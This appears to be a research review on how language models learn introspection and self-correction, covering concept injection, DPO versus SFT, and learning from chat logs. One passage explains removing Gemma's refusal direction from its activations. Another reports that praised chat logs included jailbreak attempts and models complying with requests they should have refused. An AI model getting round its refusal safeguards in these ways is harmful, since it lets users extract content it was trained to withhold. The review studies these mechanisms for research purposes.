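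The content of the pairs mattered more in another experiment. Macar and colleagues trained each of five finished chat models with DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. Detection improved in four of the five models, with false positives near zero. Pairs that rewarded an emotional style mostly increased false positives, and pairs that rewarded hedging had no effect. SFT on the same data failed again and often led models to claim injected thoughts whether or not there were any.

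### Evidence carriers and gates in Gemma

Macar and colleagues used *transcoders* on Gemma3-27B to find the circuit. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP using features that are easier to interpret. The mechanism they describe has two stages.

*Gate features* in the later layers push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. In ordinary text, the most important gate responds to words just before an emphatic "no", such as "a resounding" in "a resounding NO".

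*Evidence carriers* are features in the layers soon after the injection. Each becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction, and together they cover a very wide range. Some respond to a specific topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections. They suppress the gates, which removes the default "no" and lets the model report a detection.

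The researchers tested this by resetting features during injected trials to the values they have without an injection. Resetting at most 200 gates reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the opposite test, they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, and the model then claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. The evidence is spread across far more carriers, and the researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the two-stage account predicts.

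In the pretrained version of Gemma, this gate responded much less to injection. That model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues conclude that later training builds the gating mechanism. However, they used the finished model's transcoders on both models, and these may describe the pretrained one less accurately. They also replaced whole MLP outputs, a test that needs no transcoder. In the finished model, replacing the output of layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, while no single layer mattered in the pretrained model. But the pretrained model already couldn't tell injected trials from untouched ones, so this test couldn't show a loss of that ability.

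A larger gap is that the controlled runs used OLMo and the circuit analysis used Gemma. The runs show that contrast can produce the behaviour in OLMo, but Macar and colleagues did not look for gates in the OLMo copies they trained. The claim that comparison builds this circuit is therefore an inference from two different models.

### Removing refusal

Later training also suppresses the ability. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues computed a *refusal direction*, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and removed that component from Gemma's residual stream. With a weaker injection than in the main experiments, the results were:

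| Gemma3-27B | Finished model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Four other models also improved by varying amounts, while removing a random direction generally did not help. The gates still responded to injection after the refusal direction was removed, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. A low detection rate in a chat model may therefore mean that the model has learned to deny what its activations would otherwise lead it to report. Comparing detection rates across training stages thus mixes changes in a model's ability to distinguish injected trials with changes in its tendency to report them.

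### Bias towards "yes"

A model with a false positive rate of zero doesn't claim detections when nothing has been injected. Its "yes" answers after an injection may still not be detections, because adding a large vector might push the model towards "yes" on any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* by injecting vectors into Llama-3.1-8B while asking it either about injected thoughts or about obvious falsehoods, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The shift towards "yes" was the same for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the yes-or-no test didn't measure detection in this model.

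Lindsey used similar control questions with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the problem may be limited to smaller models. Macar and colleagues have evidence against the simplest form of this bias toward "yes" in Gemma3-27B. If a single direction in the activations promoted "yes", injecting a vector and injecting its exact opposite could not both cause a detection, but for pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both did in 23.3% of cases. A more complex bias is still possible. The gates appear to promote "no" quite generally, so a disturbance that suppresses them might make Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to other questions too.

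Asking the model *where* the injection is avoids this problem, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any one location. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was in. At the best layer and injection strength, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was right about 65% of the time and one with 8 billion about 88%, compared with 20% by chance.

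Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used ten positions and also allowed the answer "none". They read the answer from the model's first output token, so they didn't need a language model as judge. For concepts selected as easy to locate, the three models they tested named the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one.

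Zou and colleagues also found that 32 attention heads, which they called *gate heads*, influenced whether the model named any position, while one or two *router heads* in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the position of the router heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and that of the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%.

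This partly supports the two-stage account from Gemma3-27B, but the components involved are different. Macar and colleagues found that no individual attention head had much effect and that MLPs contributed most. Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate a model and may not show its real computation. The tasks also differ, since naming a position requires moving information between positions, which is what attention heads do. The three models Zou and colleagues studied were all finished chat models, so their work doesn't test whether DPO produced the heads.

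### Detecting injections or detecting anything unusual

A model could detect that something is strange without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the usual test, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but both frequently classified the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model reliably told the two kinds of manipulation apart.

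Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated concept injection in open models and found that the results were highly sensitive to the prompt. Some detection still remained unexplained after they controlled for a bias towards "yes". According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier work had not combined the full set of controls in a single measurement.

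These objections matter a great deal for whether models introspect, but less for the comparison view. A general detector of unusual activations would still be a circuit that nobody designed, and the difference in OLMo's scores between DPO and SFT would still need explaining. A bias towards "yes" is a more serious problem, because the training runs might then differ only in how easily an injection makes the model answer "yes". Testing whether the SFT version and the eight models trained from it can locate injections would help to settle this.

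### Supervised training can also work

SFT on ordinary answers fails in OLMo, but SFT can succeed when the data contain the task itself. Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into one of ten sentences and trained models with cross-entropy loss to predict the number of that sentence. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy, averaged over layers and injection strengths, rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Its score on an untrained task, identifying which of two sentences had the stronger injection, rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. The researchers describe this as generalisation, although the final score is close to the 50% expected by chance.

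Macar and colleagues likewise trained a single added vector on examples that gave the correct answer for injected and untouched trials. For concepts outside the training set, Gemma's detection rate rose by 74.7 points with no false positives. A model can therefore learn to detect injections without comparing good and bad answers. DPO differs in that it produced the ability from pairs that had nothing to do with injection.

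SFT can also affect self-report indirectly. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer prompts with randomly assigned words. It could then predict the first or second word of its answer, although its training had included no such questions. This is a different ability, but it counts against a rule that models learn to report on themselves only through preference training.

### What contrast might add

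Macar and colleagues did not identify why contrast has this effect. One possible explanation is that a pretrained model already contains the internal signal, and training only has to give it a reliable way to use that signal in its answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that a probe could recover the location of an injection even in untrained networks with random weights, because the disturbance spreads to later tokens.

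Work on models that process images as well as text also distinguishes having a signal from reporting it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model reported no injections under one prompt. When the researchers added a further direction to its activations, it reported injections in 80% of the trials that had one and named the right concept in many of these, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, the same direction mainly caused false alarms, so how a signal leads to a report can depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

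DPO might create such a route by teaching the model to answer "no" by default. OLMo's SFT version too often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and after DPO it rarely did. SFT raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of other answers only as a side effect, while DPO directly trains the model against the rejected answer. If rejected answers tend to contain unfounded claims, a model could learn to withhold a claim unless something internal supports it. This would fit the gates in Gemma and the failure of reversed labels, but nobody has tested it on the preference pairs.

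Preference pairs are also quite different from records of customer feedback. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the preference data for the related 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model as about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. A customer log would show a nine-paragraph answer, the customer's complaint and then a three-step answer, in that order. A preference pair contains both answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one, so the complaint need not appear.

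## Whether text that shows mistakes being corrected teaches correction

A preference pair doesn't show how to get from the bad answer to the better one. Some text does, such as a worked solution in which the writer makes a mistake, points it out and corrects it. According to the prediction view, a model trained on such text should learn to correct mistakes, because predicting where corrections come requires estimating which steps are wrong, but it should also learn to make the mistakes. According to the copying view, it should learn the form of a correction, such as "Wait" followed by another attempt, whether or not that attempt is better. According to the comparison view, it should learn little until training favours the corrected answer over the original.

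### Mistakes in pretraining data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on school-style maths problems written by a program. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, and the solution works them out one at a time. The arithmetic is simple, so the difficulty is in choosing the order. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out another that it depends on.

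To create "retry" data, the program inserted this mistake before some of the steps. It named a quantity that the solution couldn't compute yet, added a special token meaning "go back", and continued with a valid step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The medium training problems needed up to 15 operations and the hard ones up to 21, while the tests went up to 23 and 32:

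| Chance of an inserted mistake at each step | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| 50%, with a loss mask on the mistakes | 94.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

Masking the wrong tokens made little difference on average, so learning to predict the mistakes did no obvious harm. If two valid steps and eight invalid ones are possible at some point, and half of all steps in the data begin with a mistake, each valid step has a probability of about 25% and each invalid one about 6%. A model that picks the most probable step will therefore choose a valid one, even though it has learned to predict the mistakes accurately. With a 20% chance of mistakes in the training data, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

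Part of the gain may come from avoiding mistakes rather than correcting them. Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes, which their program made by taking a quantity from later in the solution without checking whether it could already be computed. When each step had a 10% chance of a fake mistake, the average was 95.5%, slightly higher than with genuine mistakes at the same rate. Ye and colleagues suggest that fake mistakes teach a model not to skip steps. At 50%, however, the average fell to 74.6%, perhaps because the "go back" token followed too many valid steps.

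### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

The models trained only on correct solutions already had information about mistakes. With a very small amount of extra training, Ye and colleagues could tell from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to compute, with 99% accuracy. In the rarer cases where the model had just made a mistake, accuracy was about 60%.

They used this detector to make the model discard a suspect step and try again. Accuracy on the hardest medium problems rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% after pretraining on retry data. A model that can detect a wrong step may still be unable to generate a better one.

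Ye and colleagues also tested adding the retry data only during fine-tuning. They took a model pretrained on correct solutions and applied LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. With a 20% chance of mistakes in the fine-tuning data, the average was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, which was hardly better than the original 91.8% and often worse. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 96.9%, but required as much additional text as the pretraining had. They therefore recommend including corrections in pretraining.

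The data Ye and colleagues used are much tidier than ordinary text, because every genuine mistake is of a known type and is corrected immediately. They point out that people usually delete mistakes they notice while writing, so published text rarely shows both the mistake and its correction.

### The same mistake in someone else's turn

Chat models often correct a user's mistake but leave the same one alone in their own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by giving models a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1. In one version, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the other, it was a *prefill*, text placed in the assistant's turn by someone else, as if the model had written it. The *self-correction blind spot* is

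$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{mistake in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{mistake in the user's turn})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in the user's turn and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 83% on trivial questions, 97% on school maths with inserted errors, and 89% on harder maths with real errors from a language model. None of the 14 was a *reasoning model*, which is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots.

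Models sometimes correct errors without being asked. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a piece of reasoning and had models continue from there. They fixed the error in 27% of the continuations.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used after pretraining. He counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "However", "Hmm" and "No", in eight datasets. In five ordinary ones, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The difference is very large, though the comparison is rough because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and "However" has many other uses.

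### What "Wait" shows about latent ability

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about what went wrong or what the right answer is, and adding it doesn't change the weights. The model must therefore already have been able to find the right answer, and the word only prompted it to do so.

Qwen3-14B is a particularly clear case because it can answer with or without a thinking phase using the same weights. After a mistake in its own turn, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without thinking, 84.3% with thinking, and 86.8% without thinking but with "Wait" added.

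However, every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so these scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. They are good evidence that models have a latent ability to repair mistakes, but not that they can tell when a repair is needed.

The effect may also be smaller for mistakes that models make on their own. Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their answers and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the mistakes they could have caught, since they may have missed others because they didn't know the answer.

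Tsui compared the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a mistake in the model's turn with the same position in the user's turn. Shifting the activations by the average difference, towards their values for a user's mistake, made corrections more common, including on datasets that he hadn't used to calculate the difference. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism. Tsui suspects that pretraining taught the models to associate such words with reconsidering.

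He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were unrelated to maths. LoRA had failed for Ye and colleagues, but their models' earlier training data contained no corrections. The effect of "Wait" indicates that Llama could already repair many mistakes, so the fine-tuning may only have had to teach it to start correcting them.

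### Backtracking before reinforcement learning

Habits learned from text can also determine how much a model gains from later reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

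Before this training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results (*verification*) and to give up on an approach that wasn't working (*backtracking*). Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that another model had written to display these habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at about 30% to 35%.

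The researchers also changed Llama's pretraining data. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed these habits. A larger Qwen model then rewrote both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama reached a level comparable to Qwen's after training on the documents that showed the habits, while the other group helped little. The same model rewrote both groups, so its style doesn't explain the difference.

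Llama learned the form of trying, checking and starting again from text with wrong answers, which can't have taught it how to solve the puzzles. The rewards then made that form useful. This fits the copying view of what text teaches, although here the copied form proved valuable. The evidence is limited to two small models and one game, in which it is easy to check an answer and try another.

*SkillFactory* applies a similar idea to models that lack such habits. It rearranges a model's own outputs into examples of checking and retrying, and uses them for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

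### Whose mistakes the data contain

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that supervised training on corrections worked poorly. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, two attempts at each competition maths problem. After the first attempt, they told the model to correct any error in its solution, without saying whether there was one.

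The researchers collected many such exchanges from the model. They fine-tuned it either on its successful corrections or on pairs that they made by putting a right answer after a wrong one. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The last row of the table is their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
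|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When asked to look again, the untrained model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Supervised training could teach it to leave right answers alone, but hardly increased the number of wrong answers it fixed. In one case, the trained model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right.

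One cause was a mismatch between the mistakes in the data and the mistakes the model made after training. As supervised training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts it had made earlier but worse at correcting its new ones.

The contrast was especially clear for programming, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. Supervised training on pairs taught the model to repair another model's faulty programs but not its own. Its success rate at that task rose from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost level with SCoRe's 60.6%. When it revised its own programs on a different test, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first, while those of the model trained with SCoRe scored 12.2 points higher.

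Ye and colleagues avoided much of this problem because their program inserted the kind of mistake their models tended to make. A collection of people's mistakes may not match a model's own mistakes as closely.

### Rewarding the improvement

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its current mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to teach correction. With ordinary rewards for right answers, the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this earned as much reward as learning to correct.

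SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This gives it mistakes to practise on. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha=2$, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and any other outcome adds nothing. In maths, SCoRe's second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than its first. The gain was 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

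SCoRe training took the model's second attempts at maths problems from 11.2 points worse than its first attempts to 4.4 points better, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. In programming, the share of problems that went from wrong to right nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%. The maths result is therefore mainly evidence that the model learned when to leave an answer alone, while the programming result is better evidence that it learned to correct mistakes.

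The bonus gives the comparison view some support, because it depends on the difference between a better answer and a worse one. But it scores two successive attempts by the same model, and the later attempt can use the earlier one, so it isn't preference training.

### Learning the marker without the repair

Two studies from 2026 found that supervised training can teach a model to imitate corrections without making it better at correcting mistakes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic by adding an unrelated feature to their activations, so that a model asked about probability might start writing about body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of such restarts, it restarted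 more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. They caution that they tried only one training recipe.

In the larger model, 26 sparse autoencoder features were associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, but had little effect on how often a restart helped. Starting a correction and carrying it out therefore seem to depend partly on different components.

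Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether a model that predicts corrections better also makes better corrections. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and cut each solution off at the mistake. A copy of the same model with access to a worked solution then wrote a correction from that point. The researchers replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of another training method's updates with supervised fine-tuning on the corrections that reached the right answer.

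The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections for new problems. But when they had to continue from a mistake by themselves, models trained on any of the mixtures did worse than those trained with the other method alone. Models trained only on corrections scored lower than the original models on five maths competitions, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger. Qiu and Agarwal call this a small pilot. It had only 25 and 20 test problems, and the original models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room for improvement.

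The result still fits poorly with the prediction view. One possible explanation is that the loss on a correction measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct earlier tokens. A model can lower this loss by getting better at predicting routine algebra and phrasing, without getting better at the few choices that change the direction of the solution. When the model writes the correction itself, a wrong choice of this kind affects everything after it.

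Qiu and Agarwal also found that models can recover from a mistake without recognising it. With the worked solution in the prompt, the original models recovered in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts. In a separate test that also provided the worked solution, the models identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty partial solutions as wrong. They could apparently solve the problem again without noticing where the earlier attempt had failed. Ye and colleagues found mistakes much easier to detect, but they used internal activations and looked for a single type of mistake.

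### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different parts of a correction. A model has to start a correction when something is wrong, and then it has to find a better continuation. Tsui's fine-tuning needed to teach only the start, since Llama could already repair many of the mistakes in his benchmark. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to look again started the correction, as "Wait" would, so training could help only with judging the answer and repairing it. Supervised training mostly failed at the repair. Ye and colleagues' models learned both parts from text alone, but they had a very large number of examples, with reliable markers and mistakes like the models' own.

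Ye and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence here for the prediction view. Their models learned to correct mistakes through ordinary next-token training, with no rewards and no comparison of answers. The copying view better describes the smaller Llama model in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, which learned to restart without learning to do better. The comparison view is too strong if it implies that correction always needs a contrast between good and bad answers, but rewarding improvement did help when a model had to correct its own changing mistakes.

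It is unclear how models acquire the ability that "Wait" brings out. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. A model might learn to correct mistakes from these rare examples, or it might need no examples of correction if "Wait" only makes it solve the problem again with skills it learned from correct solutions. Tsui's experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because he didn't vary the models' pretraining data.

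## What customer interaction logs contain and what models learn from them

Unlike most published text, a chat log keeps the bad answer, the complaint and the next attempt, in order. Logs also contain comments from users who were mistaken or just polite, and many conversations that end without any comment.

Companies rarely publish their support transcripts. Most research therefore uses logs of people talking to general-purpose chatbots, and the results may not fully apply to customer service.

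### How often users react

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two such collections. In WildChat, people used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where visitors test and compare models. The researchers read 108 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback:

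- rephrasing the request
- pointing out a fault
- pointing out a fault and explaining how to correct it
- asking for something that the answer left out

The router complaint points out a fault (the answer is too long) and explains how to correct it (send only the steps). The researchers found feedback in most of the messages:

| User's message in the conversation | LMSYS, messages with feedback | WildChat, messages with feedback |
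|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. These shares depend on a broad definition of negative feedback, which includes a request to label the y-axis of a plot even if the user was happy with the plot so far. Satisfied users may also leave early, in which case the later messages come mostly from people who still want something changed.

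Counting feedback on a larger scale is harder. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The next reply in the log is often no better than the one the user criticised. Taking the user's comment into account, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rated the second reply higher than the first in 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. The LMSYS conversations therefore contain many complaints followed by a reply that didn't help, and a model trained to predict these conversations will learn to produce such replies too.

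Praise is also an unreliable guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models that answered requests they should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

### Whether users' comments improve training

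Liu and colleagues then tested whether the comments were useful as training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 of the users' earlier requests, and fine-tuned two smaller models on the results. A stronger model's answers would help in any case, so they compared answers written with and without the user's complaint in view. They also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled good or bad, where DPO needs pairs. These are the scores for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat data:

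| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped the model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short handwritten questions, but made it worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

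*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that such results underrate feedback because of how researchers measure it. Besides artificial cases, the paper covers 1,000 comments from real conversations. A large model's revisions resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when another language model compared the two revisions, it often chose the wrong one. When only the revision written with the comment had resolved the issue, it preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small one's.

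The researchers also found that a model was worse at judging revisions to answers it couldn't fix by itself. On artificial cases, the large model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could also correct the original answer without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed the feedback. Models can therefore miss the signal when a user notices a fault that they don't, because they are also less likely to recognize the corrected answer as better.

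The results for real conversations are less secure than those for artificial ones. "Resolved" means that a judging model, given the comment, rated it as addressed by the revision. Human checks agreed with those ratings well on the artificial cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real ones (0.24). The comparison also covers only single revisions, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained model gave better answers to new questions. A comment can be informative about one user and still be poor training data for a model that serves everyone. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. For this reason, the researchers filtered the real comments with a model, which classified only 47.9% as applying to anyone who asked the same question.

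### What the loss mask selects

What a model learns from a log also depends on which of its tokens count toward the loss. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the token after position $t$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. The masked loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

For the router exchange, different masks lead to different lessons:

| Turns that count | What the model learns to write |
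|---|---|
| All turns | The request, the nine paragraphs, the complaint and the three steps |
| All assistant turns | Nine paragraphs after the request, and three steps after the complaint |
| Final assistant turn | Three steps after the complaint |
| User turns | The request, and a complaint about the nine paragraphs |

A customer's complaint still influences the weights when it is masked, meaning that its tokens are excluded from the loss. The loss on the reply depends on information that attention heads carry forward from the complaint, so gradient descent also adjusts how the model processes the complaint's words. The model learns to respond to complaints but gets no training in predicting when one will come. A model trained on the customer's turns instead learns to predict which answers people will object to.

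With all four masks, the complaint doesn't make the model less likely to write the nine paragraphs, because it comes after them. Suppose that 80% of the first answers in a log are too long and that nearly every one draws a complaint. A model trained on all the assistant turns will learn the mistake along with the correction, so it will open with a long answer 80% of the time and shorten it when the user objects. Training on only the final turn avoids teaching the long answer, but it teaches the short one only as a response to a complaint.

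The system in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) first has the base model turn users' comments into short rules. For example, if a user objects that a news report on a scientific paper is too technical and ignores the paper's social impact, the rules are to use an accessible style and to emphasise real-world effects. The model then rewrites its original answer to follow the rules.

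The researchers group similar conversations and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each group. Some adapters learn through DPO to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. Others learn to predict the rules from the request and the original answer, which amounts to predicting the user's objection. This second kind serves as a critic that comments on the base model's draft, and the base model revises the draft before the user sees anything.

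Wang and colleagues choose between the two kinds of adapter by checking how well the base model can predict the rules without the log. If its predictions are close, they train it to answer directly. If the predictions are far off, the comments might contain useful information the model lacks, or they might be noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. In those cases they train only a critic, so that bad feedback can't directly change how the model answers. They report better results than methods that retrieve old conversations or store memories of them.

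### Hindsight self-distillation

Another solution is to put the complaint before the answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that models often revise an answer well after reading the user's reaction. Their method trains a model to give the answer it would have given if it had seen the reaction first.

In their example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. The method doesn't generate a new answer. It puts the objection into the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and has the same model calculate how probable each token of the old answer is now. The *advantage* of the token at position $i$ compares this with its original probability:

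$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability given the conversation and the earlier part of the answer, and $q_i$ is its probability when the prompt also contains the user's next message. With invented probabilities, the start of the example might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
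| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. The largest change here is at the comma, where the answer should have ended. The correct word, YES, keeps its probability. Because the update applies to the original prompt, the model becomes more likely to stop after YES next time, without anyone complaining first.

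In expectation, this is equivalent to minimising the distance between the model's predictions without the objection and its predictions with it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i\,\big\|\,\bar Q_i\big)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the model's probabilities for every possible token at position $i$, without and with the objection. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the bar means that training treats $Q_i$ as a fixed target. The model is its own teacher, so the researchers call the method *self-distillation*.

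They trained four models on about 50,000 interactions from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. As a check, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the assistant's answers from the same conversations. Higher scores are better:

| Qwen3-4B | Before training | Hindsight self-distillation | SFT on the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
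| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (hard prompts) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

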